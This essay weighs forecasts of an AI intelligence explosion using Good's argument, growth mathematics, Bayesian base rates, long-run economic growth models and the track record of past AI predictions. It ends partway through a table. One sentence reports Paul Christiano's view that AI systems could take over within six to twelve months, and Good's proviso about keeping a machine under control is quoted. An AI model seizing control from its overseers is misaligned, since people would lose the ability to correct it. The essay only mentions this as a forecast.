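# Evaluating forecasts of a rapid intelligence explosion: base rates, selection effects and physical limits

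## What an intelligence explosion is and how a forecast of one can be judged

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, so that years of advances take months or less. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build its successor, which helps to build the next. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. A handful of computer scientists and futurists later worked out equations for it, but few people read their work.

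Forecasts of an intelligence explosion now have a much larger audience because AI companies hand much of their own research to AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems wrote only a few percent of the approved code at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, in January 2025 and more than four fifths of it by May 2026. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI within a year or two and to push economic growth far above anything on record. Many economists doubt this, as do a fair number of people who follow AI closely.

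### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

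Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 requires that the machine can design something better than itself, but steps 1 and 2 establish only that it designs better than people do. A natural way to fill this gap is to add the plausible premise that, since people will by then have built something cleverer than themselves, a cleverer designer should be able to do the same.

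Step 4 also assumes that the process repeats, with each machine designing the next. Good left this implicit, as the philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion. If the first redesign adds 10 points of some ability, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the machines improve forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink too much from one round to the next, and the rounds must not keep getting longer. Whether both conditions hold is an empirical question, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

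Good answered one objection, which B. V. Bowden had raised on British television in 1962. Bowden said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Good was guessing how steeply ability rises with effort. The current dispute over returns to research effort (how much AI software improves as research accumulates) is about a similar quantity.

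Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the four steps don't include a date, so his error is evidence about how well people time such developments and doesn't make the steps any stronger or weaker.

The current version of the argument starts from a weaker assumption. Chan and colleagues argue that the loop can begin once AI systems match expert AI researchers at roughly today's running costs, even if no machine yet outclasses everyone at everything, because a company can run so many copies. They estimate that a single leading developer's computing power could then sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. This workforce would build better AI systems, which would enlarge the workforce further.

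Much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which all the improvement comes from better algorithms, data and code, and the stock of chips stays fixed. The debate focuses on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas adding new chips takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### Three separate claims

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually expect several other things along with it. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the package as imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation. A slightly different cut makes the joints easier to see:

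- Automation: AI will soon do most or all of the work of AI research.
- Superintelligence: automated research will quickly yield systems far beyond human experts at nearly everything.
- Transformation: the economy and technology will then change at a speed without precedent.

AI research could be automated without superintelligence following quickly. Chan and colleagues describe four frictions. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, neither of which grows just because there are more researchers. Some tasks may be hard to automate and delay the rest. And some steps take time, such as training runs, which can now last three months or more. If automation multiplies research effort by ten, but the next round of advances needs ten times the effort of the last, progress continues at its old pace even though no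 humans are doing the research. Ord likewise allows for feedback loops whose gains quickly fade, and for loops that only multiply the speed of progress by a fixed number.

Superintelligence could arrive without transformation. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since somebody still has to run physical experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. A drug designed in an afternoon would still have to be tested on patients to see whether they get better. Chan and colleagues also note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general. The ability to prove theorems would not by itself enable a system to do physical work such as construction.

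The economic part of the transformation claim has a conventional threshold. Explosive growth means growth at about ten times today's rate or more, and writers often set the line at 30% a year for the world economy. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

Separating automation, superintelligence and transformation matters because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Someone who gives automation an 80% chance, superintelligence a 60% chance if automation happens, and transformation a 50% chance if superintelligence happens should give all three together a 24% chance. That person may sound like a believer or a sceptic depending on which step is being discussed. Separating the steps also shows which of them a piece of evidence bears on. Anthropic's code figures bear directly on automation, less on superintelligence,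 and hardly at all on whether world output will grow by 30% in a year.

Within each claim, the direction of change is also distinct from its speed. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their strongest arguments count only against the speed and scale that believers expect. On that view, AI will still improve itself, surpass people and change the economy, but more slowly and unevenly.

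### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Exponential" often serves as a loose word for "fast". In mathematics it means growth at a constant percentage rate. If A is the level of something, such as a population or the ability of an AI system, exponential growth obeys

dA/dt = kA,

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and k is a constant. Doubling A doubles the speed, and so every doubling takes the same time. A more general form is

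dA/dt = kAᵖ.

If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the growth rate rises with A, and A approaches infinity at a finite date.

Ord uses a simple example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computing speeds have doubled at regular intervals. If AI systems took over the work of keeping those doublings going, each doubling would make them work twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months. The table compares this with steady doubling every two years.

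| Level reached (start = 1) | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |
| Infinity | never | 4 |

The two columns are the same at the first doubling, so an observer at year 2 who knew only that the level had doubled once could not tell which process was under way.

Explosive growth is different from hyperbolic growth. An economy that grew by exactly 30% every year would be growing explosively, but the growth would be exponential because its rate would be constant. Hyperbolic growth, in which the rate itself rises, can be too slow to notice for centuries.

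Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity at year 4 literally. The usual view is that the equation describes part of the path and that something it leaves out takes over before year 4, much as exponential growth in nature tends to turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. One likely obstacle is the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. Ord shows that when improvement comes in discrete rounds, the level can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shrink towards zero length, and fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. If no round can be shorter than, say, a week, the level can't reach infinity at a finite date, however much each round adds.

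In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The reasoning behind the curve resembles the AI loop. Bacteria in a dish double at a fixed interval, but people can think, as the mathematician Hart (2026) explains in *News just in*, so more people can mean more ways to support people. When the date recently passed, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Gibbs (2026) writes in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday and that the calculation had an error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026) adds in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to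 take effect first.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections stayed relatively accurate through the 1960s, 70s and 80s and began to falter only around 1993. They failed because people chose to have fewer children, which the equation did not allow for. A hyperbola can be a useful description for decades even if its endpoint is absurd, so an absurd endpoint refutes very little. But population growth departed from the curve long before humanity ran out of room, and knowing the ultimate limits would not have helped anyone foresee that.

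A forecast of upheaval doesn't have to assume hyperbolic growth. Ord gives the example of AI research running at ten times its human pace, which would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

### Priors, base rates and Bayes' rule

Good spent much of a career on the question of how evidence should change belief, and the 1965 paper touches on it. In every practical inference, Good wrote, a rational person takes account of the initial probabilities and also of the "weights of evidence". Both have modern names. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. (Good's weight of evidence is the logarithm of this ratio.)

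Priors often come from base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. For example, if a city is building a large bridge and one in ten such bridges in the country has opened on time, the base rate for opening on time is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

Halfway through, the builders reach their midpoint milestone on schedule. Suppose that 80% of the bridges that opened on time had done so, and 20% of the late ones. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, which is 4. Bayes' rule in odds form is a single multiplication:

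odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The milestone raises the odds that the bridge will be finished on time from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. The bridge will still probably be late.

Now the builders say they are confident of finishing on time. If 95% of builders who finish on time say this, and 90% of those who finish late do too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06 and the probability rises only to 32%. Evidence that is almost as likely to appear whether or not a claim is true should barely change the claim's probability, even when it supports the claim.

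The choice of reference class can matter more than either piece of news. Suppose this firm has opened three of its six earlier bridges on time. The odds then start out even, and the same milestone raises them to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. There is no formula for choosing between "large bridges" and "this firm's bridges". The narrower class resembles the case more closely, but six bridges is a small sample.

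No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from the evidence if any arose.

The same calculation applies to an intelligence explosion, but the inputs are less certain. Williams begins the case for scepticism with a low prior, because crazy things rarely happen and the believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Suppose that this justifies a prior of 1 in 100 for the whole chain from automation to transformation. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 100 would then be needed to reach even odds. That is a lot of evidence, but three independent findings could supply it if each were five times as probable if the forecast is true as if it is false. Their likelihood ratios would multiply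 to 125 and raise the probability to 56%. The findings do have to be independent, and three impressive test results from one AI model may be closer to one finding than to three.

The prior also depends on how one describes the event. "The fastest transformation in history" belongs to a class with almost no members, while the claim that AI systems will do a larger share of AI research next year than this year continues a trend and hardly calls for a sceptical prior. A single prior for the whole forecast hides such differences, so it seems better to set one for each claim, assuming the previous claim is true.

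### Who disagrees, and by how much

Several prominent forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Previously, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are more guarded. They say that AI is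 on track to automate most AI research within a few years and that an intelligence explosion might follow.

Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt the believers' other claims. The two camps disagree most about transformation. Believers speak of a century of technological progress within a decade, whereas electricity and the internet each took decades to change how people live. Many economists also expect growth to stay well below the explosive threshold.

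## What the history of growth and technology suggests

Before considering any evidence about AI itself, forecasters can put the chance of an AI-driven upheaval in the next decade or two anywhere from about 1% to about 50%, depending on which history they start from. A long record of steady growth supports economists who expect growth to stay far below the explosive threshold. Forecasters can also start from twelve thousand years of accelerating growth, from sudden jumps in single technologies, or from how often ambitious research goals have been achieved.

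### A century and a half of steady growth

Jones (2026) reports in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has run at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Americans adopted electricity, the car, the computer and the internet in that time, and none of them visibly changed the rate. If AI belongs in the same class as these technologies, growth can be expected to stay at about 2%.

Similar reasoning gives a slightly higher growth rate for the world. Roodman (2020) sets it out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, but argues that nobody should rely on it alone. Population growth, about 1% a year when Roodman wrote, should slow to 0.7% by 2100 even on the United Nations' high projection. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady pace (1.7% a year in the United States since 1820), and growth in poorer countries will eventually slow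 as they catch up. World growth should therefore settle at 2.5% a year or less, a twelfth of the threshold for explosive growth.

Growth is similar from one year to the next because its causes barely change. The 150 years of data therefore contain far fewer than 150 independent tests of whether a new technology can change the growth rate, perhaps three if we count electricity, computers and the internet.

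No one has a simple explanation for why growth has been so steady. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce constant growth only when the modeller assumes it, usually by letting technology improve at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising much as before, so steady population growth does not seem to be the cause. Jones attributes the modest effect of computers to weak links (tasks that production cannot do without), but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

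### The long acceleration

Over longer spans, growth has sped up enormously. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0:

| Doubling complete by | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
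| 1995 | 20 |

A forecaster in 1975 who extended the right-hand column would have expected the next doubling within 15 years. It took 20.

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered a mechanism for the acceleration. Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves technology faster for everyone. And for most of history better technology led to more people, not richer ones, because populations grew until income fell back to subsistence. More people therefore had more ideas, and more ideas fed more people. If N is the population and c is a constant,

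growth rate of N = c × N.

This is hyperbolic growth, as in von Foerster's curve.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates that go back a million years. Across 37 periods, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. Kremer also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another when the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC. If more people means more invention, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang. Chance alone would produce that order one time in 24. This is fair evidence for the mechanism, although the regions also differed in other ways, such as which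 plants and animals people could domesticate.

The relation weakened in the 1960s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language companion to the paper. Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown because incomes rise once technology improves faster than population can respond, and richer people have fewer children.

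### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, or modes, with abrupt changes between them. Hanson's preferred fit in a 2000 revision has three modes.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of output during the mode |
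|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The actual economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He thought this was because the change from farming to industry was slow and still under way.

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that it will differ from industry about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. Each past mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the past speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks for the next mode. The date is much less certain, and falls anywhere between 1976 and 2120 depending on which feature of past modes he assumes will recur.

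The narrow range of doubling times is misleading. One of the three speed-ups compares hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, and Hanson concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable with output. That leaves two economic transitions. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7%), but gives a next doubling time of between two and a half weeks and four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth, while one that doubles every two weeks becomes 67 million times larger in a year. Hanson's own forecasts varied within this range. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave a doubling time of between one month and four years.

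Hanson ran a back-test using only data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the preferred three-mode fit predicted 22-fold. Output grew 37-fold. The four-term sum did well, but the industrial transition was already visible in 1900, so the test doesn't show that anyone could foresee a growth mode before it began.

The preferred fit has also matched later growth less well. At the 2020 crossover, its formula makes the economy's growth rate the average of the farming and industrial rates, giving a doubling time of 12 or 13 years. By Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson still forecasts a new mode within about a century, with the economy doubling every month or faster, but grants that the data on the earliest eras are "pretty poor".

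### Roodman's curve

Roodman, who did this work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve with random shocks to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out some technicalities, the model is

growth rate of Y = sYᴮ + δ + random shocks,

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ allows for wear and loss. The exponent B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, it is hyperbolic. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the main term by 46%.

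The shocks matter because they allow for alternative histories, such as one in which a plague delays an invention by centuries. Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BC, and actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In simulations that start from 2019, half of the paths reach infinite output by 2047, give or take 16 years. Infinite output is impossible, so a finite growth rate is a more usable measure. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, reports that the model gives a 50% chance of world growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

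Forecasts for the world economy in the 2040s therefore differ by a factor of more than ten, depending on whether they extrapolate steady modern growth or the long-run curve.

### How much weight the long-run fits can bear

The obvious objection is to the data, since nobody measured world output in 5000 BC. Roodman estimates output in 10,000 BC by multiplying a population of four million by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. He adopts an error range of plus or minus 100% for that date, 75% for AD 1 and still 25% for 1700.

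This complaint does not undermine the evidence that growth accelerated. Kremer observes that estimates of early growth rates may be wrong by a large proportion, but the rates were certainly tiny. When Roodman shifted the historical figures down or up, changing the least certain ones most, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. However, that test shifts all the figures in the same direction. Errors that vary from one date to the next could hide an abrupt change or create a false one, so the data are a poor guide to whether growth rose smoothly, as in Roodman's curve, or in steps, as Hanson proposes.

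In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a contributor who has published such a model makes a related complaint about curve fitting: any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, will "fit" if the modeller doesn't specify how the errors behave. The contributor adds that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may yield no more insight than verbal debate.

Roodman's model specifies the distribution of its errors, so it can be tested, and some of the data fit it poorly. Roodman refitted it repeatedly, each time using only the data available before a given date. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's projections, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break with the past. At every date tested since 1990, output has been low relative to the projections. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise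 finds that growth over the last half-century has been far below the long-run trend.

The predicted date has moved accordingly. With data up to 2000, Roodman's median year for infinite output was 2031. Adding the data up to 2019 moved it 16 years later, to 2047. An older hyperbola, which Hanson fitted for comparison, reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's date also moves to 2041 or 2060 when estimates back to a million years BC are added, depending on how many recent data points are included, and to 2175 when the model is fitted to population instead of output.

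An unstable economy could also collapse. When Roodman extended a related model to include natural resources that economic activity depletes, the model produced a collapse instead of a take-off. Roodman concludes only that the world economy is probably less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could lurch in either direction.

### Sudden jumps in single technologies

World output averages over thousands of technologies, so it can grow smoothly while one of them leaps ahead. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for such leaps and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record for some quantity had been rising by 5 units a year and a new device raised it by 500 at once, that would be a 100-year discontinuity. The group found ten events that clearly exceeded 100 years on at least one measure. They included the first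 nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful than earlier explosives of the same weight, and the discovery of superconductors that work at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

The group drew many of its candidates from suggestions of likely jumps, so the ten jumps are better evidence that jumps occur than of how often they occur. The chance of a jump in any given technology in any given year must be small.

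A sudden leap is also different from a lasting acceleration. Nuclear weapons suddenly changed warfare but did not change the rate of economic growth. The printing press is a closer parallel to an intelligence explosion because it helps people produce and spread ideas. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the number of books written in Europe grew faster than exponentially after the press was invented. Even so, world output took about 600 years to double over the period that includes its invention. A sudden jump in AI ability would therefore make superintelligence more likely, but it would not show that the economy would speed up as quickly.

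### How long ambitious goals take

Another approach is to ignore growth and look at how often researchers reach goals similar to building AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. The field is usually said to have started with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so researchers have been trying for 70 years.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. If something has happened s times in n trials, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens on the next trial is

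(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no successes in 70 yearly trials, the chance for the next year is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. Each further failure would lower it slightly. The chance of at least one success in the next ten years is 10 in 81, or 12%.

Laplace's rule has an awkward implication. Before any trials it gives a chance of one half, so in 1956 it would have put the odds of success within a single year at 50%, and within ten years at 91%. A more general version lets the forecaster choose the first-trial chance, f. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

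1 / (1/f + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where f is one half. The table shows how much the answer depends on f and on the starting date. Possible starting dates other than 1956 include 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose computer, and 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests.

| Start | First-year chance | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
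|---|---|---|---|
| 1837 | 1 in 2 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1956 | 1 in 2 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2012 | 1 in 2 | 6.3% | 40% |
| 1956 | 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1956 | 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1956 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Someone who started with a low estimate learns little from the 70 years of failure. If they first put the yearly chance at 1 in 300, those years lower it only to 1 in 370.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Under Laplace's rule, the ten-year figure is 12% whether trials are counted in years or months. But if trials are measured by research effort, and researchers do as much work on AI in the next ten years as in the past 70, the number of trials doubles and the rule gives a chance of about 50%. That much work is plausible for a field that has grown so fast, and AI systems that do research would add to it.

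Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, developed this approach in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". These priors use facts such as the starting date, the amount of effort and the success rate of comparable projects, but nothing about how AI works or how good it has become. Davidson favoured a first-year chance of around 1 in 300 and, after weighing several ways of defining a trial, put the chance of success by 2036 at about 8%.

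The record of steady growth is weak evidence because the same arithmetic gives different results depending on whether we count years or technologies. After 150 years without an acceleration, the chance that one begins next year is 1 in 152. But if we count technologies, electricity, computers and the internet all left the pace unchanged, which gives a 1 in 5 chance that the next one will change it.

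### The dispute over reference classes

Laplace's rule doesn't specify whether to count years or technologies, and the choice between whole reference classes is just as open. Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about that choice since 2008, both starting from a finding in psychology. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture the shops and the lists. Psychologists call an estimate based on similar past cases the outside view and an estimate based on the details of the current case the inside view.

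Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, argues for the outside view because errors pile up quickly when people reason through the details of an unfamiliar future. He says it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms, so forecasters should use concepts that have already worked where data are plentiful. He also expects people to claim that their case is special, as investors did during the dotcom boom.

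Yudkowsky replies with an argument from economics. Economists once observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the US central bank tried to exploit it by accepting more inflation, firms and workers came to expect the inflation, and the trade-off shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now known as the Lucas critique, that a regularity can't be trusted once its causes change.

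Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, with a more extreme version of Solomonoff's example. If the engineers were minds running on computers and thinking a million times faster than people, it would be strange if they still needed 18 months for the next doubling, so transistor counts should rise faster than the old trend.

This argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about its size. Very fast engineers would still have to wait for factories and experiments, and Yudkowsky concedes that the argument supports only vague, qualitative predictions. Hanson thought nobody had measured the quantities it depends on, such as how hard it is to improve a mind. In a comment on a draft, he added that leaving such factors out of a model doesn't mean the modeler thinks they are negligible.

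Yudkowsky's other complaint is that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different reference class. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry. One online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of 0%. Comparison with past cases works well for Christmas shopping because this year's resembles last year's. Yudkowsky argues that it should work much less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, and that having many competing "obvious" classes is a symptom of this. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* suggests checking a comparison by removing labels such as "singularity" and looking at the events themselves. The spread of farming then seems to imply rather little about software that improves software.

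In "Taboo Outside View", the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the phrase "outside view" because people had come to use it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts and distrust of anything that sounds weird, as well as for comparison with similar cases. The good evidence from psychology and forecasting research mainly supports comparison with similar cases, but the shared name makes the other methods seem better supported than they are. Kokotajlo proposed dropping the phrase and saying which method one means.

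Writing from outside the field, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technology has changed in the past and over what timescale to judge it, and much less about AI itself.

### A range of priors

The Lucas critique applies both to the steady growth that sceptics cite and to the earlier acceleration that believers cite, since each depended on conditions that may change. Growth of 2% a year came from an economy in which people did the research. Kremer's curve held while extra output led to extra people, and stopped holding when it no longer did. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* shows how one set of causes can account for both patterns. If good ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires a steadily growing population, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising.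 In the same models, growth speeds up again if extra output can again lead to extra people. AI systems able to do research would restore a similar link, since a company can use its extra income to buy more of them.

The long-run record is most relevant to whether automation, once it has happened, would be transformative. It provides little evidence about whether automation is near. The record of ambitious research goals is more relevant to that question, and estimates based on it range from 1% to 50% for the next ten years. Most of the spread comes from the assumed odds of success on the first trial and from whether one measures trials in years or in effort.

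A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can weight them. Suppose someone gives Roodman's curve a 10% chance of being the right guide and otherwise expects growth to stay near its recent pace. The curve implies a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2043, so the overall chance is about 5%. The curve has run too high since 1990, which is a good reason to give it little weight. But a starting estimate of 1% for explosive growth by 2043 implies a weight of at most 2% on the curve, which seems too low for a pattern that roughly held through most of recorded history.

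## How earlier predictions about AI turned out

Every twentieth-century forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early. Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. Some forecasts of AI's economic effects have been too high and others too low.

### Early dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. I. J. Good's 1965 forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000 was also wrong.

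Some early forecasts came true, but later than predicted. In 1957 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years after the prediction. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would fool a questioner 30% of the time in a short typed conversation, and language models reached that mark in the 2020s. These cases suggest that AI pioneers underestimated the work involved.

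The famous optimists were not typical of their field. When the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

One well-known forecast is still open. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Most of that window has passed, which should lower confidence in the forecast somewhat. Suppose someone in 2004 gave an 80% chance to arrival between 2005 and 2030, spread evenly over the 26 years, and 20% to "later or never". With four years left, about 12 of the 80 points remain, against 20 for "later or never", so the chance of arrival by 2030 drops to 38%. That figure accounts only for the passage of time, and anyone who also considered how good AI has become would put it higher.

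### Kurzweil's forecast of faster growth

Ray Kurzweil predicted that computing would speed up the whole economy. In a January 2001 version of the essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil argued that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, the rate that central bankers at the time treated as the upper limit. Kurzweil also expected any recessions to be shallow and short.

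FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a review from a US think tank, compares this forecast with economic growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between those two years. Kurzweil left the growth forecast out of later reprints.

The forecast growth rate of 3.5% was far from explosive, yet the economy still fell short of it while computers improved enormously. This is good evidence that better computers don't automatically raise measured growth, but weaker evidence about AI that does research, because people still did the research in those years.

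In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil accepted that productivity growth had slowed but attributed this to the statistics, because GDP counts what people pay and many digital services are free. He valued the time that Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at the minimum wage and arrived at $287 billion. By the same method, all social media were worth more than $1 trillion a year to American users.

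Even if we accept these figures, they are too small to make the forecast right. A trillion dollars was about 5% of US output at the time. Had it built up over fifteen years, it would have added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, and the shortfall was more than one point. FAI's simpler explanation is that each further jump in computing power is worth less to the people who buy it.

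Elon Musk's newer forecast of double-digit US growth within 12 to 18 months will be easier to judge, and should be settled by about the middle of 2027. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to growth since late 2020 and found that a single quarter at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the normal range, but a quarter at 5% would not. Growth of 5% in a quarter of 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that AI had changed the trend.

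### Ninety-five dated predictions

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the most embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database that two researchers had compiled from a systematic literature search. It held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median for a group of experts. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgement call because they could mean a range or a deadline. If a prediction was about AI slightly below or well above human level, he used its date unchanged.

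The results did not flatter the predictors:

- Predictions often lay fifty years or more apart, even among people classed as experts.
- About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, whenever the predictor was writing.
- Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had named much the same distances as the rest.
- Predictors did not tend to expect AI just in time to save their own lives, as a popular joke has it. Of 55 whose lifespan the researchers could estimate, only 12 named a date within five years of their expected death.

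Because of a classification error, Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, a result people still quote. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, and counted "expert authority" as "expert". Several people, including Kurzweil and Good, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

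Armstrong then compared the predictions by the predictor's occupation, with these results:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
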